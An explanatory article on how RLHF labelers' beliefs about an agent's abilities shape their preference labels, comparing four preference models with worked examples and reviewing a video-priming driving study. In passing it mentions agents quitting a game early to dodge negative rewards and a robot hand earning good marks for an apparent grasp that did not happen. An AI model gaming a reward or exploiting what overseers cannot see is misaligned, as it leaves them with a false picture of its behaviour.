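# How labelers' beliefs about an AI agent's abilities affect the preferences they give in RLHF

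## What does a labeler judge in RLHF, and where can a belief about the agent enter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that turns what happens into a number, and the learning system (the agent) learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks nobody knows how to write a good rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the household robot and the self-driving car in city traffic as examples. It also describes the effects of badly written rules, under which agents have, for instance, quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. In RLHF, people compare pieces of the agent's behaviour and report which they prefer, and the agent trains on their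 answers.

Two research groups independently proposed learning from such comparisons in 2011. The method was later named RLHF, and the release of ChatGPT made it famous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains how developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against that reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

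A labeler compares two behaviours and reports which one is better. Most RLHF methods treat the report as a statement of what the labeler wants. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the report also depends on how capable the labeler thinks the agent is.

### From a comparison to a changed agent

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the procedure that later work has largely followed. The agent controls a simulated robot body or plays an Atari game while a program records what it does. The program cuts the recording into short clips, called segments, and picks pairs of them, favouring pairs for which several versions of the reward model make different predictions about which clip the labeler will prefer. A labeler watches both clips and marks one as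 better, marks them as equally good, or declines to compare them, in which case the pair is left out of the data. A neural network then learns a reward function from all the choices so far, and the agent trains to maximise the reward this network predicts. As the agent's behaviour changes, it produces new clips to compare. The agent's training, the labeling and the fitting of the reward function all run at the same time.

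The labelers in those experiments were contractors who worked from one or two sentences about the task and clips one to two seconds long. They compared hundreds or thousands of pairs, spending three to five seconds on the average comparison. They had to supply anything else they needed to make a judgement, including any idea of what the agent would do after the clip ended.

Some newer methods leave out the reward function and fit the agent's behaviour directly to the choices. Dandekar and colleagues point out that these methods make the same assumptions about where preferences come from as methods that use a reward function, so the problem of interpreting a choice is the same.

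A labeler's comparison of two clips is both a judgment of the behaviour they show and a training signal that changes what the agent does later, often in situations that neither clip contained. A labeler who thinks only about judging the clips can ignore how skilled the agent is, but one who thinks about the effect on training has a reason to ask whether the agent could repeat what the clip shows, and what it would do next.

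### States, values and the rule for choices

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, such as the position and speed of a car, and the agent takes an action a, such as turning the wheel. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The dynamics, P, give the probability of each next state given the current state and action, which in this example means how the car and the road respond to the driver's decisions. Each step also brings a reward r. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

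From these pieces come three quantities. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that one can expect from it if the agent follows policy π:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting in s and following π.

The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a and follows π from then on. The advantage is the difference between the two:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

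An action with a positive advantage is better than what the policy does on average in that state. Under an optimal policy, which researchers mark with a star, no action has a positive advantage, because the policy already takes the best actions available.

The π in these formulas is central to this subject because it makes a state's value depend on how the agent acts. A chess position with a long and difficult forced win is worth much more to a grandmaster than to a beginner, although both want to win and play by the same rules.

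The last piece of standard equipment links scores to choices. Researchers assume that the labeler gives each segment some score and picks the higher one most of the time, with more mistakes when the scores are close. For segments σ₁ and σ₂ the usual formula is

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[score(σ₁) − score(σ₂)])).

This is the logistic choice rule, also called the Bradley-Terry model after a 1952 paper. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The inverse temperature, α, sets how consistently the labeler picks the segment with the higher score. With α = 1, a score gap of 2 means that the labeler picks the better segment 88% of the time. With α = 0.1, the same gap gives 55%, and with α = 5, the labeler almost always picks the better segment. Training adjusts the reward function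 to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this rule.

The rule allows for some careless answers. Christiano and colleagues allowed for more by assuming that labelers answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even on easy pairs. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons. But a labeler who distrusts the agent will lean the same way on every pair where trust matters, and collecting more labels from the same person will not correct this.

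The formula does not specify how to score a segment. Most work uses the sum of the rewards inside the segment, but some papers have proposed scores that account for what could happen after it.

### Two roads to the same place

A clip can end before the most important outcome. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a clip of a car moving at high speed toward a brick wall, which ends just before the crash. In a second clip, the car escapes the wall with a scrape. Only the second clip contains any damage, so the sum of rewards within each clip favours the first. Knox and colleagues expect most readers to prefer the second, because it is obvious that the car in the first is about to crash.

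Dandekar and colleagues give an example where, unlike in the wall example, the better choice depends almost entirely on who is driving. A car can reach its destination by a short road along the edge of a cliff or by a longer road well away from it. The labeler sees a clip of part of each drive, and the car doesn't fall in either. The cliff road is faster, and it is the better choice for a car that can reproduce the clip exactly and continue just as well. The long road is better for a car that might go over the edge, either because it drifts a little while imitating the clip or because it copies the clip perfectly and then drives badly after it ends.

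Suppose, with invented numbers, that arriving is worth 10, that the drive subtracts 2 on the short cliff road and 4 on the long road, and that a fall counts as −100. Ignore discounting and assume the long road has no risk, so it is worth 6. If the labeler thinks the chance of a fall on the short road is p, that road is worth 8(1 − p) − 100p, or 8 − 108p. The two roads are equal when p is about 1.9%. A labeler who thinks the car will never fall values the short road 2 points above the long one and, with α = 1, chooses it 88% of the time. A labeler who thinks the chance is 5% values it 3.4 points below the long one and chooses it about 3% of the time. Both labelers assign the same values to the outcomes and have watched the same clips, but their labels would suggest opposite preferences.

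### What can lie behind a choice

The most familiar factor in a labeler's judgment is what the labeler wants, which is what RLHF is meant to learn. One labeler may care more about speed than another, or less about a scratched bumper.

A labeler's preferences also depend on how they think the world works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, illustrate this with a robot on a small grid that should reach a treasure quickly. In one segment the robot moves to the left end of the grid, and in the other it takes one more step and heads toward the treasure. A labeler who believes that the left end is a dead end prefers the second segment. A labeler who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers the first. Both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly, but they disagree about the dynamics. Such mistakes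 are common outside toy examples. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, cite evidence that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. In their own study, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game about setting a spacecraft down between two flags. An estimated set of mistaken beliefs about the controls fitted the players' actions better than the game's true physics did. Labelers judge rather than act, but it is hard to see why that would make the same misconceptions disappear.

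A labeler also has to judge what the agent actually did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Labelers watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they gave good marks to a grasp that had not happened. They knew what they wanted and how balls behave, but they had misread the scene.

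The labeler also has a belief about how capable the agent is, and the two people on the cliff road differ in this belief. They could agree on the value of time, the grip of the tyres and every movement in the clips, yet still disagree about what this driver will do on the next bend. Dandekar and colleagues define this capability belief in terms of the policy the labeler expects the agent to have after training, so it concerns the future agent more than the one in the clip. They leave open where the belief comes from. A labeler may rely on how the agent seems to behave now, on experience with similar machines, or on a guess at the best that such a machine could ever do. The same researchers tested whether this belief affects people's choices, using videos of a simulated self-driving car.

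These ingredients can be hard to separate. Marklund and Van Roy describe the future that a labeler imagines as a policy and a set of dynamics, which in principle separates the driver from the road. But steering gear that does not do what the driver commands could belong to either, and Dandekar and colleagues count it among the agent's limitations. Beliefs about ability can also affect beliefs about what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) note that a labeler who sees only part of what happens could fill in the rest from prior expectations about the agent's policy. A labeler who thinks highly of the robot hand would presumably be quicker to see a grasp in an unclear video.

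### Why the choice alone cannot settle it

The learning algorithm has access to none of this, because it receives only two segments and a mark showing which one the labeler preferred. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) makes the general point that the algorithm cannot observe a person's reward function and has to approximate it from preferences.

If labelers see everything, follow the logistic rule and score segments by total reward, as is usually assumed, then unlimited comparisons reveal the total reward of every possible sequence of events, up to a constant that doesn't affect what is optimal. Lang and colleagues restate this known result, which holds because each choice probability corresponds to exactly one score gap. For example, when α = 1, a labeler who picks one segment over another 88% of the time must score it about 2 points higher.

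But the gap measures a difference in whatever the labeler was scoring. The doubtful labeler chooses the cliff road 3% of the time, which implies a gap of 3.4 in favour of the long road. Time alone should have produced a gap of 2 in favour of the cliff road. An algorithm that assumes the labeler fully trusts the driver can explain this only by adding a penalty of 5.4 for driving near the edge. That treats the labeler's doubt about the driver as a dislike of edges, which the labeler doesn't have. The penalty would remain in the reward function even if a far better driver later trained on that function.

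Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of the difficulty. They split a person's behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which covers everything that leads from wishes to actions, including false beliefs. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the two consistent. Watching the person for longer therefore doesn't identify the true reward function. Preferring simple explanations doesn't either, because a planner that pursues the exact opposite of the person's wishes can be about as simple as one that pursues those wishes.

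The theorem is about people acting in the world, though comparing two clips is also an act from which an algorithm infers a reward. It is a worst-case result, because it allows planners that no one would find plausible, and the paper acknowledges that existing methods can do well on well-specified problems. Still, in the cliff road example, separating the labeler's trust in the agent from the labeler's own taste takes an assumption beyond the choices themselves. In RLHF, researchers make that assumption through the preference model, which specifies what goes into the score.

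## How can a belief about the agent be written into a model of preferences?

The four models below all use the logistic choice rule and differ only in how they score a segment. A belief about the agent can enter through the score, because each score either ignores the rest of the task or accounts for it in some way.

In the formulas, a segment σ has T steps, numbered 0 to T − 1. It begins in state s₀ and ends in s_T, the state the agent reaches after its last action. Σ means a sum over these steps.

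### Four ways to score a clip

The oldest and most common score is the partial return, the discounted sum of the rewards inside the segment:

score(σ) = Σ γ^t r_t.

Christiano and colleagues popularized this score. It excludes anything that happens after the clip, so a labeler who follows this model has no use for a belief about the agent. The model is implausible for some tasks. Knox and colleagues mention chess, Go and soccer, where the reward stays constant until the end of the game. Under partial return, any two mid-game clips of equal length would tie, even if one side is about to be checkmated in one of them.

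Knox and colleagues proposed replacing the rewards with optimal advantages:

score(σ) = Σ γ^t A*(s_t, a_t).

Regret is this sum with its sign reversed, and measures how far the behaviour falls short of perfect decisions. A segment without mistakes has a regret of 0, the best possible. Their example is a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. In one clip the agent takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that the labeler is equally likely to pick either. The regrets are 0 and 4, because each wrong step wastes one move and requires another to undo it. With α = 1, the regret model predicts that the labeler picks the clip that moves toward the goal 98% of the time.

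The regret model assumes that the agent will act optimally after the clip ends. It also assumes that the labeler can recognise an optimal action, which Knox and colleagues concede is less likely when the labeler has little expertise.

Dandekar and colleagues keep the form of the regret model and change the policy behind the advantages:

score(σ) = Σ γ^t A^belief(s_t, a_t).

Here A^belief is the advantage under π_belief, the policy the labeler believes the agent has. It is calculated as if the agent follows this policy after the clip ends. If the labeler believes the agent is perfect, A^belief equals A* and the model becomes the regret model.

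Their formal definition of a capability belief is the action-value function of the imagined policy, which assigns a number to every action in every state. It can therefore represent the belief of a labeler who trusts a self-driving car on an empty motorway but distrusts it in a crowded car park, which a single grade for skill could not.

Imagining an imperfect agent also changes the scale of the scores. No advantage is above zero under an optimal policy, but advantages can be positive under a mediocre one, because a clip can show better behaviour than that policy produces on average. Suppose the labeler in the grid example imagines an agent that moves toward the goal on half of its steps and stands still on the other half. From n cells away it needs 2n steps on average, so the value there is −2n. A step toward the goal has an advantage of −1 − 2(n − 1) + 2n = 1, and a step away has −1 − 2(n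 + 1) + 2n = −3. The two clips now score 2 and −6, a gap of 8, compared with 4 under the regret model. A low opinion of the agent can therefore strengthen a labeler's preference, as it does here, because a slow agent takes longer to undo a step away from the goal.

The bootstrapped return keeps the rewards inside the clip and adds an estimate of what will follow:

score(σ) = Σ γ^t r_t + γ^T V(s_T).

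V(s_T) is the reward the labeler expects from the clip's final state onward. Marklund and Van Roy let V be any function of the state and do not require it to be accurate. They write the formula without discounting and keep the totals finite by subtracting from each reward the long-run average reward of the future the labeler imagines. We use a discounted version here to make comparison with the other models easier.

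Some of these ideas predate the papers now associated with them. In an appendix, Knox and colleagues tested a bootstrapped return with optimal values because they thought people might ignore the value of the state where a clip begins. Marklund and Van Roy analysed advantages under a policy that need not be optimal, assuming that both the labeler and the learning algorithm know that policy. Dandekar and colleagues interpreted the policy as the labeler's own belief about what the agent can do.

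### One choice under all four models

Dandekar and colleagues use a small decision problem to show why the imagined policy matters. The agent first chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The risky action leads to a state where the agent must act again, and there it either wins or loses. The labeler compares two one-step clips, one showing the safe action and the other the risky action. Both clips end before anything has been won or lost.

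Suppose a win gives a reward of +1, a loss −1 and the safe action 0, with a discount factor of 0.9 and α = 2. Neither clip contains any reward, so under partial return both score 0 and the labeler picks the risky clip half the time.

Under the regret model, the agent will certainly win from the risky state, so that state is worth 1, or 0.9 one step earlier. The risky action is optimal and has an advantage of 0, while the safe action has an advantage of −0.9. Multiplying the 0.9 gap by α gives 1.8, which the logistic rule converts to a 0.86 probability that the labeler prefers the risky action.

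If the labeler thinks the agent wins 90% of the time, the risky state is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, or 0.72 after discounting, and the probability falls to 0.81. If the labeler thinks the agent wins 30% of the time, the risky state is worth −0.4, or −0.36 after discounting, and the probability is 0.33. In general, if the labeler puts the chance of a win at q, the gap is 0.9(2q − 1), so the preference reverses at q = 0.5.

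The bootstrapped return gives the same 0.81 and 0.33 when V contains the same two estimates.

| Model | Score of a segment | After the segment ends | Chance of choosing the risky clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ γ^t r_t | Nothing counts | 0.50 |
| Regret | Σ γ^t A*(s_t, a_t) | The agent acts perfectly | 0.86 |
| Belief-based | Σ γ^t A^belief(s_t, a_t) | The agent acts as the labeler imagines | 0.81 if it wins 90% of the time, 0.33 if 30% |
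| Bootstrapped return | Σ γ^t r_t + γ^T V(s_T) | The labeler's estimate V stands for the rest | 0.81 if V is 0.8 in the risky state, 0.33 if V is −0.4 |

Mild doubt about the agent is hard to detect in such data. A labeler who imagines a perfect agent but chooses slightly less consistently, with α = 1.6, also picks the risky clip 81% of the time, so this pair alone cannot distinguish mild doubt from less careful labeling. Strong doubt is easier to detect. With the rewards fixed, the regret model gives the risky clip a probability of at least 0.5 for any positive α, so it cannot explain the labeler who chooses that clip 33% of the time.

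As on the cliff road, however, a learning algorithm can fit the labelers' choices by changing the rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) writes partial return and regret as one formula, a sum over the steps of some function g, where g is the reward for partial return and the optimal advantage for regret. The belief-based model has the same form, with A^belief as g. If an algorithm fits g to choices and treats the result as a reward, it will assign the risky action 0.72 more than the safe one when the labels come from the trusting labeler, and 0.36 less when they come from the doubtful one. The true immediate reward is 0 for both actions. The difference between the two learned functions comes entirely from the labelers' opinions of the agent.

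The same paper shows that this confusion can be fairly harmless when labelers imagine a perfect agent. In every state, the best action has an optimal advantage of 0 and all others have less. An agent that treats these advantages as rewards does best by choosing the action with the highest one in each state, which is also optimal under the true rewards. This result depends on learning the advantages without error, and the paper also studies what happens when they are only approximate.

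### Why the belief-based and bootstrapped models often agree

The advantage-based score and the bootstrapped return gave identical answers, even though their formulas look very different, because terms cancel. Knox and colleagues work out this cancellation for optimal values, and the same algebra holds for any policy.

Take deterministic dynamics, where an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. The action value is then the immediate reward plus the discounted value of that next state:

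Q^π(s_t, a_t) = r_t + γV^π(s_(t+1)).

Subtracting the value of the current state gives the advantage:

A^π(s_t, a_t) = r_t + γV^π(s_(t+1)) − V^π(s_t).

To discount it, multiply by γ^t:

γ^t A^π(s_t, a_t) = γ^t r_t + γ^(t+1) V^π(s_(t+1)) − γ^t V^π(s_t).

When one adds these up over the segment, each state in the middle appears twice. Its value enters with a plus sign as the place where one step ends, and with a minus sign and the same discount as the place where the next step begins. All of these pairs cancel, and only the two ends remain:

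Σ γ^t A^π(s_t, a_t) = Σ γ^t r_t + γ^T V^π(s_T) − V^π(s₀).

This sum telescopes, and the right-hand side is the bootstrapped return minus the value of the starting state. If both clips start in the same state, V^π(s₀) is the same in both scores and drops out of the gap. The belief-based model and the bootstrapped return then predict the same choice, provided that V comes from the same imagined policy. Researchers usually compare clips of equal length, so the discount γ^T is the same for both clips, and it makes no difference whether one writes it separately or folds it into V.

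The baseline V^π(s₀) also depends on what the imagined agent would do at the start, but it cancels when one action's advantage is subtracted from the other's. Suppose the labeler who expects a 90% chance of winning imagines an agent that always takes the risk. The starting state is worth 0.72, and the advantages are 0 for the risky action and −0.72 for the safe one. If the labeler instead imagines an agent that takes the risk half the time, the starting state is worth 0.36 and the advantages are 0.36 and −0.36. The gap between the two advantages is 0.72 in both cases.

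Under the same formula, a capability belief sometimes has no effect. If the risky clip runs one step longer and shows the win, and the safe clip runs one more step in which nothing happens, the task is over by the end of both clips, so both end values are 0. The scores then differ by the discounted win, 0.9, whatever the labeler thinks of the agent, and all four models give 0.86. Beliefs about the future also cancel if two clips of equal length end in the same state, since the labeler adds the same estimate to both.

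The models can predict different preferences when clips start in different states. On the grid where each step has a reward of −1, suppose the first clip starts 3 cells from the goal and moves away to 4, while the second starts 10 cells away and moves closer to 9. Assuming a perfect agent afterwards and no discounting, the bootstrapped returns are −1 − 4 = −5 and −1 − 9 = −10. They favour the first clip because it ends nearer the goal, even though the agent moved the wrong way. The summed advantages are −2 and 0, which favour the second clip, where the agent moved the right way. With α = 1, the predicted chance of choosing the first clip is 99% under the bootstrapped return and 12% under regret.

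Knox and colleagues put these options into one formula by giving separate weights to the starting value, the reward inside the clip and the end value. Partial return has weights of 0, 1 and 0; regret in a world without chance has −1, 1 and 1; and the bootstrapped return with optimal values has 0, 1 and 1. Marklund and Van Roy note that one could also add a term for the starting state to their score. How much weight people give to the start of a clip has to be measured.

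The models also differ when an action can lead to several states, because Q averages over those states while the clip shows only the one that happened. The sum of advantages then equals the right-hand side of the telescoping formula minus the luck, which is the difference between what each step delivered and what its action delivers on average. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a risky action brings either +11 or −10 with equal probability, after which the task ends, and a safe action brings 0. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the right decision. Under the regret model, the winning and losing clips both score 0 and the safe clip scores −0.5. Under the bootstrapped return, the scores are 11, −10 and 0. A labeler who judges decisions therefore prefers the losing gamble to the safe choice, while one who judges outcomes strongly prefers the safe choice. Knox and colleagues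 suspect that people can judge either way, and that training and the labeling interface influence which they do.

### An unreliable driver or a slippery road

Dandekar and colleagues built their risky-or-safe problem by adapting this gamble so that whether the risk pays off depends on how well the agent acts in the risky state, rather than on chance. They add that even a deterministic agent's later decisions can be a risk from the labeler's point of view, because the labeler's choice influences only the action in the clip and the labeler must take the later decisions as given.

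The two versions are so close that choices may not reveal which one a labeler has in mind. Suppose an agent means to follow policy π, but at each step there is a probability ε that it takes one of its n available actions at random instead. Its chance of moving from state s to state s′ is

(1 − ε) Σ_a π(a|s) P(s′|s, a) + (ε/n) Σ_b P(s′|s, b),

where the sums run over the available actions. The first part covers the steps on which the agent does what it meant to do, and the rest covers its random errors.

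Now imagine an agent that always does what it means to do, in a world with slippery dynamics:

P_slip(s′|s, a) = (1 − ε) P(s′|s, a) + (ε/n) Σ_b P(s′|s, b).

In this world, an action sometimes has the effect of a different, random action. If the reliable agent follows π here, its chance of moving from s to s′ is the average of P_slip over the actions that π selects. This is the same expression as for the unreliable agent, so both descriptions produce the same sequences of states with the same probabilities. If the rewards depend only on the states, as when a fall is equally bad whatever caused it, every state also has the same value in both. If the rewards also depend on the actions, one has to average them in the same way.

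In Marklund and Van Roy's framework, the imagined policy and dynamics affect a preference only through the futures that they jointly produce. Under the bootstrapped return, a labeler who expects the agent to make mistakes and one who expects good actions to fail therefore give every clip the same score if they predict the same futures, and no number of comparisons will tell them apart. In the risky-or-safe problem, for example, one labeler may think that the agent chooses the winning action 90% of the time, while another may think that it always chooses that action but that the action fails 10% of the time. Both value the risky state at 0.8 and pick the risky clip with probability 0.81.

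The belief-based model agrees in that example because all the problems occur after the clip. It can distinguish between the two beliefs when something could go wrong during the clip. In another example, two clips have the same starting point, endpoint and duration, and the rest of the drive from that endpoint is worth 8. In one clip, the car passes along a cliff edge, where there is a 2% chance of a fall, which carries a penalty of 100. The car doesn't fall in either clip. The example uses no discounting and α = 1.

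If the labeler thinks that the driver might make steering errors, those errors are part of the imagined policy and the road is deterministic. The telescoping formula then applies, and because the two clips have the same start, rewards and end, the model predicts that the labeler is equally likely to choose either. If the labeler thinks that the road might throw even a perfect driver off, the danger is part of the dynamics, and the state at the edge is worth 0.98 × 8 − 0.02 × 100 = 5.84. The advantage excludes the luck of getting past the edge safely, so the clip along the edge scores 8 − 5.84 = 2.16 less than the other, and the model predicts that the labeler chooses it about 10% of the time.

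The belief-based formula therefore leaves out part of the cliff-road example that motivates it. Dandekar and colleagues worry that the car might go over the edge while imitating the clip, and also that it might drive badly afterwards. With deterministic dynamics and a shared starting point, the formula captures only the bad driving afterwards, because the difficulty of repeating the clip affects the value of the starting state, which cancels. To include the danger during the clip, a modeller has to describe the agent's unreliability as part of the world or use a different score.

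One can always rewrite a belief about the agent's random errors as a belief about slippery dynamics, but the reverse is not always possible, because the world can do things that no action of the agent would cause. For example, a gust of wind may push a car across two lanes when no turn of the wheel could move it that far in one step. If a labeler fears such gusts, no belief about the agent's policy can represent that fear.

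The distinction matters in practice because the two beliefs lead to different choices when the agent changes. A labeler who distrusts the driver should choose differently after the steering software is upgraded, while one who thinks the road is icy has no reason to. Researchers could therefore separate beliefs that look identical in a fixed set of choices by changing the agent while keeping the road the same, or by changing what labelers know about the agent.

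### Which policy does the labeler imagine?

The belief-based model requires an imagined policy without settling which one it is. In the risky-or-safe problem, the choice between the candidates can decide the label. The chances of winning in this table are invented:

| Policy the labeler imagines | Assumed chance of a win | Chance of choosing the risky clip |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current policy | 30% | 0.33 |
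| The policy typical of similar agents | 50% | 0.50 |
| The policy expected after training | 60% | 0.59 |
| The best policy this agent could ever have | 90% | 0.81 |
| A perfect policy | 100% | 0.86 |

A well-informed labeler could hold all five of these opinions without contradiction. The label would then depend on which ones the labeler considers relevant to the question being asked.

If it is the current policy, the meaning of a label changes during training. A person could reject the risky clip in the first week and prefer it in the fourth because the agent has improved. A dataset that pools labels from both weeks would seem to contain a contradiction, although neither the person's wishes nor the clips have changed. Some other work also treats feedback as a comparison with what the agent currently does.

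A belief based on similar agents has the opposite weakness, because it can stay the same throughout training and miss everything particular to the agent being trained. For example, someone whose idea of a self-driving car comes from a model several years old may judge a new car as if it had the old one's abilities.

An estimate of the policy after training best fits the purpose of the labels, since that policy is the agent that will act on them. It is also the hardest estimate to form, because the labeler would have to know something about the amount of data, the learning algorithm and the limits of the hardware. The estimate is also circular, because the outcome of training depends partly on the labels the labeler is about to give.

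If an agent has limits that training cannot remove, the best policy it could ever have is not a perfect policy. Dandekar and colleagues simulate such limits with an ε-greedy agent, which takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the best action it knows. Their simulated labeler assumes a value of ε and imagines the best behaviour possible for an agent with that much randomness. If that value is wrong, the labeler overrates or underrates the agent. A labeler who assumes ε = 0 imagines a perfect agent, as in the regret model.

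All of these candidates make the simplifying assumption that the labeler's opinion stays the same while the clips play. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that a labeler could instead be uncertain about the dynamics and learn about them from a clip. The same could hold for beliefs about ability. A clip of a car overtaking cleanly shows a risk, but it is also evidence that the car can overtake, so a labeler who began with doubts might think the car more capable by the end.

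## Do people change their preferences when their view of the agent's ability changes?

Doubts about a driver and doubts about a road can lead to the same choices, but an experiment can separate them by changing only what people know about the driver. Dandekar and colleagues did this with priming, psychologists' term for showing people something before a task to shift what they believe. One group of participants saw a video of a simulated car driving well, another saw a video of it crashing, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips.

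### How the driving study worked

In each pair, one clip showed faster driving and the other showed more cautious driving. In one example, the car overtook another vehicle in one clip and stayed behind it in the other. The car drove legally in every clip, so participants had to weigh time against risk, as on the cliff road. If it had run a red light in one clip, most people would probably have rejected that clip whatever they thought of the car, and their answers would have been little evidence of how much they trusted it.

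Under the partial return and regret models, the opening video should not affect preferences, because neither model includes the labeler's opinion of the car. The belief-based model predicts that people who think the car is capable will choose the faster clip more often. The bootstrapped return model predicts the same if the labeler's estimate of the future depends on the car's skill. A difference between the groups would be evidence against partial return and regret, but would not distinguish between the other two models.

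Someone who distrusts the car may also prefer that it stay behind because it might get the manoeuvre wrong next time. The belief-based formula does not always account for this worry, and on the cliff road it does not. The experiment is therefore a better test of the general idea that trust affects preferences than of the formula.

Participants also reported their confidence in each choice, and Dandekar and colleagues analyzed only the answers given with extreme confidence. They averaged these answers for each person to measure how far that person leaned towards the faster or the more cautious driving.

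The averaging matters because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Someone who hates waiting behind lorries, for example, will probably choose the faster clip repeatedly. Fifteen answers from each of 138 people therefore contain much less independent evidence than 2,070 answers from different people. An analysis that treated the answers as independent would make chance differences between the groups look more reliable than they are.

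The researchers recruited 259 people, and 146 remained after attention checks, which catch participants who aren't following the task. The final analysis included 138 people, 46 in each group, and left out 47% of those recruited.

### The difference between the groups

The main test was the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all 138 averages and checks whether some groups tend to rank higher than others. Because it uses ranks, it does not require the averages to follow a bell curve, which is useful here because averages based on a few answers can easily bunch at the extremes.

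The result was p = 0.033. If the videos had made no difference, a separation at least this large would occur by chance about 3.3% of the time. This test indicates that the groups differ somewhere, but it does not identify which ones. For that, the researchers compared the groups two at a time:

| Groups compared | p-value |
|---|---|
| Good driving and crash | 0.015 |
| Crash and no video | 0.229 |
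| Good driving and no video | 0.847 |

People who had seen good driving leaned more towards the faster clips than people who had seen the crash (p = 0.015, below the usual threshold of 0.05). Making three comparisons raises the odds of getting a low p-value by chance, so a common precaution is to divide the threshold by three. The result is still below that stricter threshold of about 0.017. The p-values for the other two comparisons are well above both thresholds.

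Dandekar and colleagues also report Cliff's delta, because a p-value does not measure the size of a difference. Delta was 0.31 for the two groups that saw videos. Calculating it means pairing every person in one group with every person in the other, which gives 46 × 46 = 2,116 pairs. Delta is the share of pairs in which the person who saw good driving leaned more towards speed, minus the share in which the person who saw the crash did. It is 0 if neither group tends to lean further towards speed, and 1 if everyone who saw good driving leaned further than everyone who saw the crash.

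If there were no ties, a delta of 0.31 would mean that the person who saw good driving leaned more towards speed than the person who saw the crash in about 66% of pairs, compared with 50% if the two groups had answered alike. By a common rule of thumb, a delta below 0.33 is small.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. With 46 people per group, a rough calculation gives a 95% range from about 0.08 to 0.54, so the true difference could be anywhere from barely noticeable to large.

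Dandekar and colleagues describe their tests as conservative, meaning that they are more likely to miss a real difference than to report a false one. This description has some basis, because ranking the averages discards how far apart people were, and averaging discards differences between the pairs of clips. Conservative tests make the difference between the two video groups more credible. But when such a test finds no difference, that is only weak evidence that none exists, which affects how to read the comparisons with the control group.

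### Neither video group differed reliably from the control group

People who saw a video of the car at its best made different choices from people who saw it crash, but neither group differed reliably from people who saw no video. The results therefore do not show that a crash video makes people more cautious than they would have been, or that a video of good driving makes them bolder.

However, the comparisons with the control group had little chance of detecting an effect. If the control group's true position was halfway between the other two groups, each video shifted people by a delta of about 0.155. With 46 people per group, an ordinary test at the 0.05 level would detect a shift of that size only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 220 people per group. By these rough estimates, it is unsurprising that neither comparison found a significant difference,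 even if both videos worked.

Judging by the p-values, the control group may also have been closer to the people who saw good driving than to those who saw the crash. This is only weak evidence, because a large p-value for one comparison and a smaller one for another do not establish that the two gaps differ. Perhaps participants arrived with a fairly good opinion of self-driving cars, and only the crash gave them a reason to change it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) found a similar pattern when people trained a virtual dog whose ability the researchers had described as "bad", "alright" or "good". Only the "bad" group's feedback differed from that of the others.

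Of the three groups, the control group is most like labelers who start work without any special introduction to the agent. Such labelers' opinions of the agent presumably vary less than opinions across the two groups that watched a crash or a faultless drive, though the study does not measure this. If they do vary less, differences in trust among ordinary labelers would affect their choices less than the two videos did.

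### Did the videos change beliefs, and did the beliefs change the choices?

Dandekar and colleagues propose that the video changes what a participant believes about the car, and that this belief changes which clip the participant prefers. The group comparison tests these two steps only together.

To check whether participants' beliefs about the car's ability had changed, the researchers asked them to write about the car in their own words and used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to score the answers. They conclude that a simple intervention such as a short video can influence beliefs about an agent's ability.

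A free-text question is less likely than a rating scale labelled "How capable is this car?" to suggest to people that their trust is under study. Using a language model also means that the same scorer reads every answer. But the scores measure belief indirectly. A participant who writes that the car went off the road may only be describing the video. GPT-4 would presumably give that answer a low score, even if the participant expects the car to drive well after training. The theory concerns beliefs about the car's capability after training, so the score could measure the wrong thing.

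A single score also cannot show whether a participant trusts the car to judge a gap when overtaking, which is the opinion that matters most for the overtaking pair.

The second step, from belief to choice, has no separate test. Researchers often examine such a step with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that belief is scored from 1 to 5 and that people who saw good driving score 2 points higher than people who saw the crash. Suppose also that among people who saw the same video, each extra point of belief goes with choosing the faster clip 5 percentage points more often. The estimated effect through belief is then 2 × 5 = 10 percentage points. If the total difference between the groups were 12 percentage points, belief would account for most of it. If belief were unrelated to choice among people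 who saw the same video, the estimated effect through belief would be zero, even though the videos had changed both beliefs and choices.

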